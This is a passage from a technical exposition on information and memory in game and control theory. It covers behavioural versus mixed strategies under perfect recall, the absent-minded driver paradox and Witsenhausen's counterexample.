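For the seller, step 1 gives the joint distribution of the price and the advertising decision once the afternoon agent has seen the price. Because the price is then known, step 2 gives the probability 2x/(1 + 2x), and step 4 gives the rule that compares w with this probability.

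### A missing argument in the substitution

Step 5 requires a stronger result than the preceding lemma in the 2022 paper. Step 5 holds fixed the state of Nature and the other players' random numbers, and changes only z's draw. The lemma's proof averages over all of these.

The forgotten coin example shows that matching the mixture on average may not be enough. Suppose Bob again sees Alice's card but not the coin. Under the mixture, he plays L and R equally often after T, and also after B. If Alice and Bob draw separately with the mixture's frequencies, each of the four pairs of cards still has probability 1/4. But the connection between the coin and Bob's card is lost, so (heads, T, R), which never happened under the mixture, now has probability 1/8.

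With perfect recall this cannot happen. To supply the missing argument, it is enough to show that, given what z knows, the player's own random numbers are independent of Nature and of the other players' random numbers. They are independent at the start. Her agents then alternately observe and act. Given the record so far, a new observation depends only on Nature and the other players, and a new action depends only on her own random numbers, so learning either one preserves the independence. Since z remembers the whole record, conditioning on what he knows amounts to learning these observations and actions one after another.

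When Bob has forgotten the coin, he learns Alice's card without knowing what she saw. Her card depends on both the coin and the shared draw, so learning it makes the two dependent. If the card is T, heads implies the first plan and tails implies the second.

The same argument strengthens the theorem. Heymann and colleagues let the behavioural strategy depend on ν and on the other players' strategies. One reason is that a conditional distribution is arbitrary at readings that have probability zero. If the coin always lands heads under ν, for example, the proof does not specify what Bob should do after tails, and his rule may be wrong for a fair coin. But the player learns nothing new about her own random numbers from her observations, so she can update their distribution from her own record alone, without using ν or anyone else's strategy. If the agents draw from this distribution, a single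 behavioural strategy works for every ν and all strategies of the other players, as in finite games.

### Finite trees, infinite sequences and variable orders

Kuhn's 1953 theorem covered finite trees, and Aumann's 1964 version covered countably many choices from Borel sets in a fixed order. In the 2022 theorem by Heymann and colleagues, the order may vary, but the player acts only finitely many times. They recover Kuhn's result as a special case and know of no earlier theorem for infinitely many alternatives except Aumann's.

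Neither of the two later theorems includes the other. Only Aumann's theorem applies to an investor who trades every day forever, because she has infinitely many agents and the 2022 proof must start its substitutions with a last agent. A doctor who chooses doses from a continuum for two patients arriving in random order fits the 2022 theorem directly, but doesn't fit the fixed order that Aumann's theorem assumes.

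A variable order may be less of an obstacle, though, for a player with perfect recall. Simpson and Yüksel's translation introduces one imaginary agent for each turn, and it ran into difficulty when a real agent could not tell which turn he was taking. Perfect recall removes that difficulty among the player's own agents, since each knows who has gone before him. The doctor could then be described by a "first patient" agent and a "second patient" agent, who always act in that order. Aumann's theorem probably covers many such cases after this relabelling. The advantage of the 2022 version is that it needs no relabelling and does not require an order for the other players' agents.

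### Players who are unaware of parts of the game

All these theorems assume that a player knows which actions are possible, even if she doesn't know which ones others have taken. Foo and Schipper extend Kuhn's theorem to players who are unaware of some actions. Their model has several trees instead of one. The fullest tree contains every physical move, and the others leave some out. When a player acts in one tree, her information set may lie in a less detailed tree, which represents the game as she conceives of it at that moment. She can take only actions she is aware of.

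This changes the meaning of a mixed strategy, because a player cannot randomize at the outset over plans that include actions she has not yet thought of. Foo and Schipper therefore treat both mixed and behavioural strategies as conjectures that other players or an outside observer might hold about how she will play. Two strategies are equivalent if they reach every position in every tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

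Perfect recall now also requires that a player never lose awareness of something she once considered. Even so, it is not sufficient by itself. Foo and Schipper give an example in which player 1 chooses left, middle or right, but player 2 has never conceived of "right". (The letters here are not theirs.)

- After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and after b he chooses again, between c and d.
- After "right", he chooses between c and d immediately. Since he cannot conceive of "right", he believes that player 1 chose "middle" and that he himself has already chosen b.

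Player 2 forgets nothing he did, so he formally has perfect recall, but he remembers an action that he never took. Suppose his mixed strategy is "a and c" or "b and d", with probability 1/2 each. After "middle", he never plays b followed by c, so an equivalent behavioural strategy must choose d with certainty at the second decision. After "right", the mixed strategy leads to c half the time. He has the same information in both situations, so the behavioural strategy would have to choose c with probability both 0 and 1/2.

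Foo and Schipper exclude such cases with a condition they call nondelusion, which requires that whatever a player considers possible include a copy of her actual position, perhaps with less detail. Under this condition and perfect recall, they prove that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. The proof uses the recipe and the cancelling product from the finite case. The field model needs no separate condition because an agent's atom always contains the actual configuration.

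A player's conception of the game may also differ from what physically happens. Her strategy can then lead to one position in the less detailed tree and to the copy of a different position in the full tree. Foo and Schipper show that their theorem holds for the actual course of play as well as for the courses the players imagine.

The converse, that perfect recall is necessary, is harder to prove. The proof for ordinary games uses a mixture that brings the player to both of the histories she confuses, but an unaware player may be unable to reach those histories. In another of Foo and Schipper's examples, a player can conceive of only two of her four actions. If she took either of the other two, she would become aware of both but would not know which she had taken, so she lacks perfect recall. But she never takes an action she cannot conceive of, so no mixed or behavioural strategy leads to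 the position where her memory fails, and every mixed strategy still has a behavioural equivalent.

Foo and Schipper restore the converse by requiring at least two actions at every decision and constant awareness for each player along every path of play, although different players may be aware of different things. Constant awareness is a heavy restriction because it excludes players who discover new possibilities during the game, and such discovery is much of the reason for modelling unawareness. They regard it as essentially the weakest condition that works. The example with four actions rules out one natural alternative, under which awareness may grow but never shrink. It does not show that every condition between that alternative and constant awareness would fail.

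The results would also change if people could do things without conceiving of them. Foo and Schipper mention a fighter pilot who, in the stress of combat, presses a button he is not considering and does not notice the mistake. If the player with four actions could make such a mistake, she could reach the position where her memory fails, and mixed strategies would again achieve more than behavioural ones.

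## A driver who cannot tell the first exit from the second

In the previous cases, each agent knew which of the player's decisions was his, even if he did not know what she had seen or done. Piccione and Rubinstein remove this knowledge in the best-known example of their 1997 paper. A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he has to spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

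### The plan made in the bar

The driver cannot plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because he has to treat them alike. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. But he can also toss a coin at each exit. If he drives on with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

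A fair coin gives 5/4. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Tossing coins can therefore help a person who has no opponent, which would be impossible if he never met the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this observation to a 1957 paper by Isbell. They also prove a converse, that if one play passes through an information set twice, there are payoffs for which random choices beat every pure plan. Their proof assigns a payoff of 1 to a single ending that requires two different actions at that information set, and 0 to all other endings. A pure plan can't reach that ending because it prescribes the same action on both visits, but random choices sometimes reach it.

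The driver has to toss the coin at the exits, because tossing it in the bar to choose between his two pure plans gets him at most 1. The two card players had the opposite problem, since they needed a shared toss and did worse by drawing separately.

### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin to toss and plans to drive on. He will pass both exits, so when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, whereas his plan is worth 1. He wants to change the plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if this reasoning is sound, he would have left at the first exit, so he must be there now and should drive on.

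With a coin the difficulty takes a different form. Under the best plan, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits he meets are first exits. When he reaches one, he therefore believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first. Suppose that he now reconsiders p, and that the new value will apply here and at any later exit. If α is his probability of being at the first exit, his expected payoff is

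α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). For α = 3/5 this gives p = 1/3. The change appears to raise his payoff from 8/5 to 9/5, but a driver who made it on every trip would average only V(1/3) = 1.

A driver who expected to use p = 1/3 would assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and would then prefer p = 1/2. The only value he would prefer when he expects to use it is p = 4/9. If he instead lets his belief α vary with p as he maximises, he chooses p ≈ 0.53. The table compares the expected payoffs of these choices, calculated at the bar.

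| How the driver chooses p | Probability of driving on | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| best plan in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| maximising at the exit, with α depending on p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| the value that leads back to itself | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| one revision, with α = 3/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| best plan without a coin | 1 | 1 |

### Changing the action at one exit only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver weighs different things in the bar and at an exit, but deny any inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, quote the argument's two premises. The first is that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is. The second is that whatever reasoning holds there also holds at the other exit, and he knows this.

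Let c be the probability that he drives on at the other exit, and b the probability he now chooses for this one. He is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + c). If so, driving on is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c and leaving is worth nothing. If he is at the second, his payoff is b + 4(1 − b) = 4 − 3b. Altogether he expects

[b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)] / (1 + c) = [4c + b(4 − 6c)] / (1 + c).

If c is below 2/3, he should drive on with probability 1, and if c is above 2/3, he should leave with probability 1. In both cases b differs from c, which contradicts the second premise. So c must be 2/3, and the formula then no longer depends on b. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its average value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

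This agrees with the plan made in the bar because 4 − 6c is also the slope of V at c. A small change in p alters the action at both exits, and its effect on V is the sum of the effects at each. A driver who changes only one action, without knowing which, adds the same two effects and divides the sum by 1 + c. Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this rule in their original paper and proved that the best plan always satisfies it.

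A plan can pass the test without being the best plan. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. Always leaving passes the test, because a driver who continues past the first exit and leaves at the second gets 0 instead of 1. But always driving on is worth 2. Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this as a drawback of the test. Another drawback is that, with the original payoffs and no coin, neither action passes. Dai asks why the driver should not simply recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out.

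The theorem also assumes that the information sets form a partition. This assumption fails if a driver recognises the first exit when he is there but is unsure at the second whether it is the first. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board uses non-partitional information to construct a best plan that fails the test.

### Counting exits and counting trips

The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain such a change in *The Forgetful Passenger* with a passenger who controls nothing. The car turns off at each exit with probability 1/2, so it reaches the end of the highway with probability 1/4. At an exit, the passenger believes with probability 2/3 that it is the first, so for him the probability of reaching the end is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 at the end of the highway is therefore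 worth buying at an exit but not at the start.

Nothing is wrong with either judgement. A passenger who buys at every exit buys one ticket on half the trips and two on the others, and half of the trips with two tickets win. The average profit is

½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = $5.

The passenger holds more tickets on the trips that go further. The driver's figure of 8/5 is likewise an average over the exits he reaches, so it counts twice any trip that reaches the second exit. Only these trips have a nonzero payoff, so the average is 2V(p)/(1 + p), or 8/5 at p = 2/3. This average is the right basis for bets offered at every exit, but the driver receives the payoff for his journey only once.

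Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver* (a different Schwarz from the one who extended the necessity of perfect recall), proposes counting trips instead. A third of the driver's trips end at the first exit. On the other two thirds, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If he also assumes that his choice of p applies at both exits, the trip is worth 4p − 3p² at an exit, the same as in the bar.

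Each way of counting therefore needs a different assumption about what the driver controls if he is to keep to his plan. He keeps to 2/3 if he counts exits and can change only his present action, or if he counts trips and his choice applies at both exits. If he counts trips but can change only his present action, driving on is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and leaving is worth only 4/3, so he departs from the plan.

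Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver who counts trips can also be exploited. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a road has one exit or two, and he always drives on. At an exit he gives each road probability 1/2, so he accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if the road has one exit and costs $1 if it has two. If somebody offers him the bet at every exit, he loses $2 on the longer road, and so loses an average of 45 cents a trip.

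Schwarz also objects that Aumann, Hart and Perry leave the driver indifferent among all values of b, so it is unclear how he can be certain that he will choose 2/3. This is a fair complaint, but it applies to most equilibria in which somebody randomises. Schwarz is wrong, however, to object that no choice satisfies the two premises if the first exit also has a payoff of 1. The slope in b is then proportional to 3 − 6c, so c = 1/2 satisfies both premises, and 1/2 is also the best plan to make in the bar.

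### Whether the driver can control his later self

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the premises of Aumann, Hart and Perry are plausible, but see no reason why they should be the only ones. They argue that a driver who changes his mind now might well take this as evidence that he will do the same in identical circumstances later. They describe a computer that works out the rational probability at each exit and asks the driver to confirm it. If he refuses, the computer installs a program that drives on with another probability p* at this exit and any later one, without asking again, so in this case he can control his later action.

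If he thinks that he would have confirmed at an earlier exit, his belief is 3/5, and refusing in favour of p* = 1/3 looks better. But if he would refuse, the computer would not be asking him a second time, so he must be at the first exit, where refusing gives him 1 and confirming gives at least 4/3. He therefore faces the same circularity as the driver without a coin, and what he should answer depends on what he expects himself to do.

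Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm position on how to resolve the paradox. They do call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Most of the other papers that the journal published alongside theirs also end with 2/3, each by restricting in its own way when the driver can reconsider or what he can change. (Each of their own two papers has a passage that exchanges the probabilities of leaving and driving on.)

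### Two agents in place of one driver

The story's tree has a decision node for each exit, and both nodes are in one information set because the driver cannot tell the exits apart. Driving on at the first node leads to the second, so any play that includes this move crosses the information set twice. The story is therefore not a game under Kuhn's definition, which does not allow a play to cross an information set more than once. Piccione and Rubinstein drop this restriction and call the resulting kind of forgetfulness absentmindedness.

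Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, defends the restriction that no path meets an information set twice. Gilboa argues that one can and should formulate every decision problem to satisfy it, and that the paradox then disappears. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents, who are equally likely to act first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. Their game has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which each drives on with probability 2/3.

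Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would see the drive home as a game between two agents. They add that the game has an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other drives on. This equilibrium is worth 2, more than the driver can achieve in the original problem.

The slides by Heymann and colleagues describe the same situation with information fields. Agents a and b each choose S (stay on the highway) or T (turn off). Nature has two states. In state ω_a, agent a acts at the first exit, and agent b acts at the second if a stays on. In state ω_b, the agents swap roles. Each agent knows only whether he is active (the car has reached his exit) or idle (the other agent has already turned off). With configurations written as (ω, u_a, u_b), the atoms are as follows.

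- Agent a, active: (ω_a, S, S), (ω_a, S, T), (ω_a, T, S), (ω_a, T, T), (ω_b, S, S), (ω_b, T, S)
- Agent a, idle: (ω_b, S, T), (ω_b, T, T)
- Agent b, active: (ω_b, S, S), (ω_b, S, T), (ω_b, T, S), (ω_b, T, T), (ω_a, S, S), (ω_a, S, T)
- Agent b, idle: (ω_a, T, S), (ω_a, T, T)

An idle agent's action does not affect the payoff. The model is causal if a comes first in state ω_a and b comes first in state ω_b. The first agent is then always active, and whether the second is active depends only on Nature and the first agent's action. The model is therefore playable.

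The slides' claim that trees cannot model the driver's problem as it stands is true of the original story, but this version has a tree of Kuhn's kind. Nature moves at the root, and each agent has one information set for being active, with a node after each of Nature's moves. No play crosses either set twice. Dividing the driver into two agents removes the difficulty before the information fields are used.

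### Why perfect recall fails under every ordering

Let a and b be agents of one player, the driver. To show that he lacks perfect recall, we have to rule out every configuration-ordering φ, not just the natural one. Let W be the set of configurations in which φ puts b before a. Perfect recall requires each agent to recognise when the other has gone before him, so W must be one of the four events in I_a, and its complement must be an event in I_b.

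1. W = ∅. Agent a always comes first, so b must know what a did. But "a turns off" contains four configurations, and the events in I_b contain none, two, six or eight.
2. W = H. Agent b always comes first, and a must know what b did. This fails in the same way, because "b turns off" also has four configurations.
3. W is "a is idle". The complement, "a is active", would have to be an event in I_b. It has six configurations, but the only event of that size in I_b is "b is active", which is a different set. For example, (ω_a, T, S) belongs to the first and not to the second.
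4. W is "a is active". The complement, "a is idle", would have to be an event in I_b. The only event there with two configurations is "b is idle", and the two sets have nothing in common.

So no configuration-ordering works. Under the natural ordering, W is the event ω_b, which belongs to neither field. An active agent does not know whether the other has acted before him. In the model, this represents the driver's confusion about the exits.

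### What the fields leave out

The model can now be tested against the driver's own calculation. Let the two states of Nature be equally likely, and let a and b stay on with probabilities p and q when they are active. If a comes first, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − q) + pq = 4p − 3pq. If b comes first, it is 4q − 3pq. The average is

2p + 2q − 3pq.

If p = q, this is 4p − 3p², as in the bar. But the player may choose p and q separately, and p = 1 with q = 0 gives 2. Agent a then always stays on and agent b always turns off, so the car gets home whenever a comes first. No other choice gives more, because the formula is linear in each variable and so has a maximum where p and q are each 0 or 1. The player therefore doesn't need to randomize, and her payoff of 2 is higher than the driver's 4/3.

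The fields therefore describe a player who is better off than the driver, and the gap grows as the order becomes less even. If a comes first with probability π, the payoff is 4πp + 4(1 − π)q − 3pq, and the better of the two asymmetric plans gives the larger of 4π and 4(1 − π). At π = 1, the player always gets home with that plan. If p = q, π cancels out, as it should, since the original story has no such move by Nature.

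A driver could obtain the extra payoff with two slips of paper, one marked "stay" and the other "turn". At each exit he draws a slip from his pocket without looking at the other, obeys it and throws it away. Half the time he draws "stay" first and then "turn", which gets him home, so his average payoff is 2. The random draw corresponds to Nature's choice of which agent comes first. But the slips are a form of memory, because what is left in his pocket depends on whether he has already passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly exclude such external devices.

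To recover the original problem, one has to require the agents to behave alike. Let σ exchange their roles, so that σ(ω_a, x, y) = (ω_b, y, x) and σ(ω_b, x, y) = (ω_a, y, x). The requirement for pure strategies is

λ_b(h) = λ_a(σ(h)) for every configuration h.

Measurability cannot guarantee this condition, because it restricts each agent's strategy separately. Making the fields coarser would not help, because even if both fields were trivial, agent a could always stay on and agent b could always turn off.

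The condition must also apply to the probabilities of a behavioural strategy, so that p = q, with separate draws at the two exits. The best symmetric strategy, p = q = 2/3, has the same outcome probabilities as a mixture of four pure plans.

| Action of a | Action of b | Probability | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 4/9 | 1 |
| S | T | 2/9 | 2 |
| T | S | 2/9 | 2 |
| T | T | 1/9 | 0 |

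The average is again 4/3, but two of the four plans treat the agents differently. If every plan in a mixture must be symmetric, only the first and last remain, and the player gets at most 1. The coin helps the driver because it sometimes makes him act differently at the two exits, which he cannot do on purpose.

Requiring identical strategies also differs from Gilboa's approach, which is to look for a symmetric equilibrium. With the original payoffs, both approaches lead to 2/3. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, both agents always leaving is a symmetric equilibrium, but the best identical strategy is for both always to drive on.

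The difficulty comes from the rule that an agent acts only once. An agent's field can leave out any past event, so the model can represent someone who has forgotten a coin, a card or an earlier choice. But each agent has his own strategy, and the player can give a and b different instructions. In effect, each agent knows who he is. The driver at an exit doesn't know whether he is a or b, and no choice of I_a and I_b can represent this.

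Isbell's interpretation gives the extra condition a practical meaning. Piccione and Rubinstein report that he thought of the decision-maker as an organisation whose many agents share its interests and act on different occasions. If headquarters prints one sheet of instructions for everybody, the agents must behave alike, whatever each of them knows. If it can print two different sheets and distribute them at random, the unrestricted model is correct and the value is 2.

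One can also avoid the condition by using a single agent, who sits in the bar and chooses p from the interval [0, 1]. His field is trivial, and Nature supplies two independent random numbers that determine whether the car drives on at each exit. The payoff is 4p − 3p², so he chooses 2/3. With only one agent, the player automatically has perfect recall. But this model has no agent at the exits, so it cannot be used to ask whether the driver should reconsider when he gets there.

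## Two controllers, the second of whom does not know what the first saw

The driver's two agents could not tell which of them was acting first. In a famous problem that Witsenhausen published in 1968, three years before the paper on information fields, the order is fixed and both controllers know it, but controller 2 does not know what controller 1 saw. When a system is linear, its costs are quadratic, its noise is Gaussian and its controller remembers everything, the best rule is linear. Witsenhausen's counterexample showed that this can fail when one controller does not know what another knew.

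Nature draws a number x0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is a number, not the symbol for a field.) Controller 1 sees x0 exactly and adds u1, which moves the state to x1 = x0 + u1 and costs k²u1². Controller 2 sees y = x1 + v, where v is independent noise with standard deviation 1. He then chooses u2 and pays (x1 − u2)². The two controllers want to minimise the expected total,

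J = E[k²u1² + (x1 − u2)²].

Controller 1 therefore has exact information but pays to act, while controller 2 acts for free but has to guess x1 through noise.

A configuration is h = (x0, v, u1, u2). The information fields are

- I_1 = the events {h : x0 ∈ B},
- I_2 = the events {h : x0 + u1 + v ∈ B},

where B is any Borel set of real numbers. The model is sequential, because I_1 concerns only Nature and I_2 concerns only Nature and u1. But I_2 contains neither I_1 nor 𝒰_1. For example, if v = 0, then x0 = 1 with u1 = 0 gives y = 1, and so does x0 = −1 with u1 = 2. Controller 2 can't tell these cases apart, so he knows neither the sign of x0 nor what controller 1 did.

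### What memory would be worth

If controller 2 also remembered x0, the cost would be zero. Controller 1 would do nothing, so x1 would equal x0, and controller 2 would choose u2 = x0. He would not need to remember u1, because he could infer it from the plan. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves the same for a chain of any number of controllers who remember all earlier readings.

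Letting controller 2 remember u1 instead of x0 would be almost as good. Controller 1 could choose u1 = εx0 for a tiny ε, and controller 2 could recover x0 as u1/ε. The cost would be k²ε²σ², which they could make as small as they like. It could not be zero, because then u1 would always be 0 and would reveal nothing about x0.

### The benchmark

Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so k²σ² = 1. For any rule controller 1 uses, controller 2's best response is the conditional mean of x1 given y, so the problem reduces to choosing controller 1's rule.

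Suppose that controller 1 uses a linear rule, x1 = t·x0. The total cost is then

(1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1).

The cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615, if the first controller does nothing (t = 1), and 1 if it cancels the state completely (t = 0). Zhu and Başar show that the minimum over linear rules is exactly 0.96, attained at both t ≈ 0.958 and t ≈ 0.042. Adding a constant to u1 would only increase the effort, so 0.96 is also the minimum cost over affine rules.

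Some published figures differ slightly. *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) lists 0.961852, which cannot be right because doing nothing gives a lower value. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) reports 0.9587, which is below the true minimum because it is an average over random samples.

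Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves the state to 5 if x0 is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Its cost is about 0.4043, less than half that of the best linear rule. The table divides the cost into controller 1's effort and controller 2's error.

| Possible values of x1 | Effort | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 itself (do nothing) | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| 0.958·x0 (a best linear rule) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
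| ±5 (Witsenhausen's rule) | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| about ±4.05 (the best pair) | 0.3635 | 0.0013 | 0.3648 |
| near 0, ±6.5, ±13.2, ±19.9 | 0.1319 | 0.0354 | 0.1673 |

The last row is a rule that Lee, Lau and Ho found in 2001. Its seven steps slope slightly upwards. Improvements since then have been tiny. Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached 0.16692462 in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), and the 2014 work on deterministic annealing reached 0.16692291. The solver in Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019) reached 0.166897, with rules very close to the record ones from a 2017 algorithm. In 2025 Telsang and colleagues obtained 0.166927 in simulation. The best known cost is about 0.1669, but nobody has a formula for the exact minimum.

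### How an action carries information

Controller 2 needs to know only x1, not x0, and controller 1 can make x1 easier to guess. Under Witsenhausen's rule, x1 is either 5 or −5. The noise has standard deviation 1, so the sign of y almost always reveals which. This is signalling, in which controller 1's action changes the state and also gives controller 2 information through the reading y.

A linear rule signals poorly because it leaves x1 normally distributed, with values so close together that noise blurs neighbouring ones. Under such a rule, controller 1 can reduce the error only by shrinking the whole distribution, which takes a lot of effort. If he instead uses a few well-separated values, he has to move the state only as far as the nearest one. Using more values reduces the movement, but controller 2 will confuse them if they are too close together.

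Mitter and Sahai proved that nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. With σ = 1/k, Zhu and Başar's formula gives a best linear cost of 1 − k², which approaches 1 as k shrinks. Suppose instead that controller 1 rounds x0 to the nearest multiple of 1/√k. This moves the state by at most half that distance, so his effort costs at most k/4. Controller 2 rounds y in the same way and is wrong only if the noise exceeds 1/(2√k), which becomes extremely rare as k shrinks. The total cost therefore approaches 0.

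Telsang and colleagues derive an equation that separates the two effects of controller 1's action. If his rule is optimal, then for every x0

k²u1 = −E[x1 − u2 | x0] − ½E[v(x1 − u2)² | x0].

The first expectation measures how moving the state would change the error if u2 stayed the same. The second, the signalling term, measures how the move changes the error by altering y, and therefore u2.

*Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust, 2025) applies the same idea to a long sequence of states, which controller 1 transforms into a sequence that is easy to communicate. Zhu and Başar study longer chains, in which the middle controllers must both interpret a signal and send a new one. With three controllers at the benchmark values, a numerical search over linear signalling rules found three local minima. The cost is about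 0.901 if controllers 1 and 2 share the work, and 0.958 if controller 1 does nearly all of it or if neither does much. Sharing the work is best at σ² = 25, but not below about 21.9 or above about 28.2.

### When the best rule is linear

Witsenhausen's example does not mean that linear rules are never optimal. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove exactly when they are. If σ is at most 1/2, the best rule is linear for every k. For larger σ it is linear exactly when k is at least

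(2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark's 0.2. It approaches 2 as σ grows.

The theorem also shows that some nonlinear rule is better than the best affine rule at k = σ = 1, since the threshold for k at σ = 1 is about 1.57. Telsang and colleagues had concluded that affine rules were optimal there because their simulations found rules almost identical to the best affine ones. The difference may be too small for their method to detect.

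Below the threshold, the ratio x1/x0 under the optimal rule does not converge as x0 grows, but keeps varying between different limits. A rule made of finitely many straight pieces cannot do this, so the staircase rules can approach the minimum cost but never reach it. Wu and Verdú had already shown in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* that the optimal rule is strictly increasing, which excludes exactly flat steps.

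### Who affects whom, and what is passed on

Witsenhausen classified systems by the relations between their agents. For an agent s who acts before an agent t, three relations matter:

- s affects t's information if some event in I_t depends on u_s.
- s passes on his information to t if I_s ⊂ I_t.
- s passes on his action to t if 𝒰_s ⊂ I_t.

Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019), in *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems*, define the main classes of sequential systems using fields:

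- A system is static if no agent affects another's information.
- It is classical if every agent passes on his information to all later agents.
- It is partially nested if every agent passes on his information to those later agents whose information he affects. "Quasi-classical" is another name for the same class.
- It is nonclassical if it is not partially nested.

Every static system and every classical system is partially nested, and some systems are both. In the two-agent examples here, Nature tosses two coins. Alice sees the first coin and acts, and then Bob acts.

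| What Bob sees | Alice affects his information | She passes on her information | She passes on her action | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the second coin | no | no | no | static |
| the first coin | no | yes | no | static and classical |
| the first coin and Alice's action | yes | yes | yes | classical |
| only Alice's action | yes | no | yes | nonclassical |

The first three systems are partially nested. With two agents, a partially nested system is always static or classical. It is static if Alice does not affect Bob's information, and classical if she does, because Bob must then also know what she knew. A partially nested system that is neither static nor classical needs a third agent. In one example, Bob sees the first coin and Alice's action, and Carol sees only the second coin. The system is not static, because Alice affects Bob's information, and it is not classical, because Carol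 acts last and does not know what the others knew. It is still partially nested, because nobody affects Carol's information.

In the 1968 problem, controller 1 affects controller 2's information but passes on neither his own information nor his action, so the system is nonclassical.

If all the agents belong to one player and act in a fixed order, perfect recall implies that the system is classical. The converse fails in the table's second row, where Bob knows what Alice knew but not what she did. Control theorists, including Nayyar and Teneketzis, often say that classical systems have perfect recall, but they mean only that the agents remember past information.

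### Solving a problem backwards

With classical information, one can find the best strategies by dynamic programming, starting with the last agent. Suppose that everything is finite and each agent's record r contains all readings and actions so far. (Adding the actions changes nothing, since agents with memory of past information can work them out from a pure plan.) If c is the total cost, the last agent's problem is

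V_T(r) = min over u of E[c | r, u],

and each earlier agent's problem is

V_t(r) = min over u of E[V_(t+1)(r′) | r, u],

where r′ is the record after he takes action u and the next agent receives a reading.

The calculation works because the record determines what an agent should believe about Nature. He discards every state of Nature that would have produced different readings after the recorded actions, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. He does not need to know why the earlier agents acted as they did, so the last agent's rule is best whatever strategies they used. Nayyar and Teneketzis call such a rule sequentially dominant.

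Their example shows what goes wrong with nonclassical information. Nature chooses ω = 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 sees ω and chooses u1 = 0 or 1, then agent 2 chooses u2 = 0, 1 or 2, and the cost is (ω + u1 − u2)². If agent 2 knows ω and u1, he should always choose ω + u1, which costs nothing. If he knows only u1, two different plans still cost nothing:

- Agent 1 chooses u1 = ω, and agent 2 chooses u2 = 2u1.
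- Agent 1 chooses u1 = 1 − ω, and agent 2 always chooses u2 = 1.

But if agent 1 follows one plan and agent 2 the other, the cost is always 1. Agent 2 has no rule that is best against both of agent 1's rules, because what agent 2 can infer about ω from u1 depends on the rule agent 1 used to choose it.

The same happens in the 1968 problem. Suppose controller 2 reads y = 1 at the benchmark values. If controller 1 does nothing, the best guess for x1 is 25/26, or about 0.96. Under Witsenhausen's rule, it is 5·tanh(5), or just under 5. Controller 2's problem therefore cannot be solved before controller 1's.

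Searching over controller 1's rules is also difficult because the cost is not convex. The two best linear rules each have a cost of 0.96, but the rule halfway between them, x1 = x0/2, has a cost of 1.11. A search that starts near one good rule and makes only small improvements can miss a better one elsewhere.

### Making the information static

Another approach is to replace the problem with a static one, in which nobody affects anybody else's information. Ho and Chu introduced such a reduction for partially nested systems in 1972. Suppose that controller 2 sees both x0 and y. Since he knows controller 1's rule γ1, he can calculate u1 = γ1(x0) and subtract it from his reading:

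y − γ1(x0) = x0 + v.

For the second controller, seeing x0 and x0 + v is as good as seeing x0 and y, because he can compute either pair from the other. Since x0 + v depends only on Nature, the new problem is static. In general, this reduction to a static problem requires that each agent can remove the effects of earlier actions from his readings.

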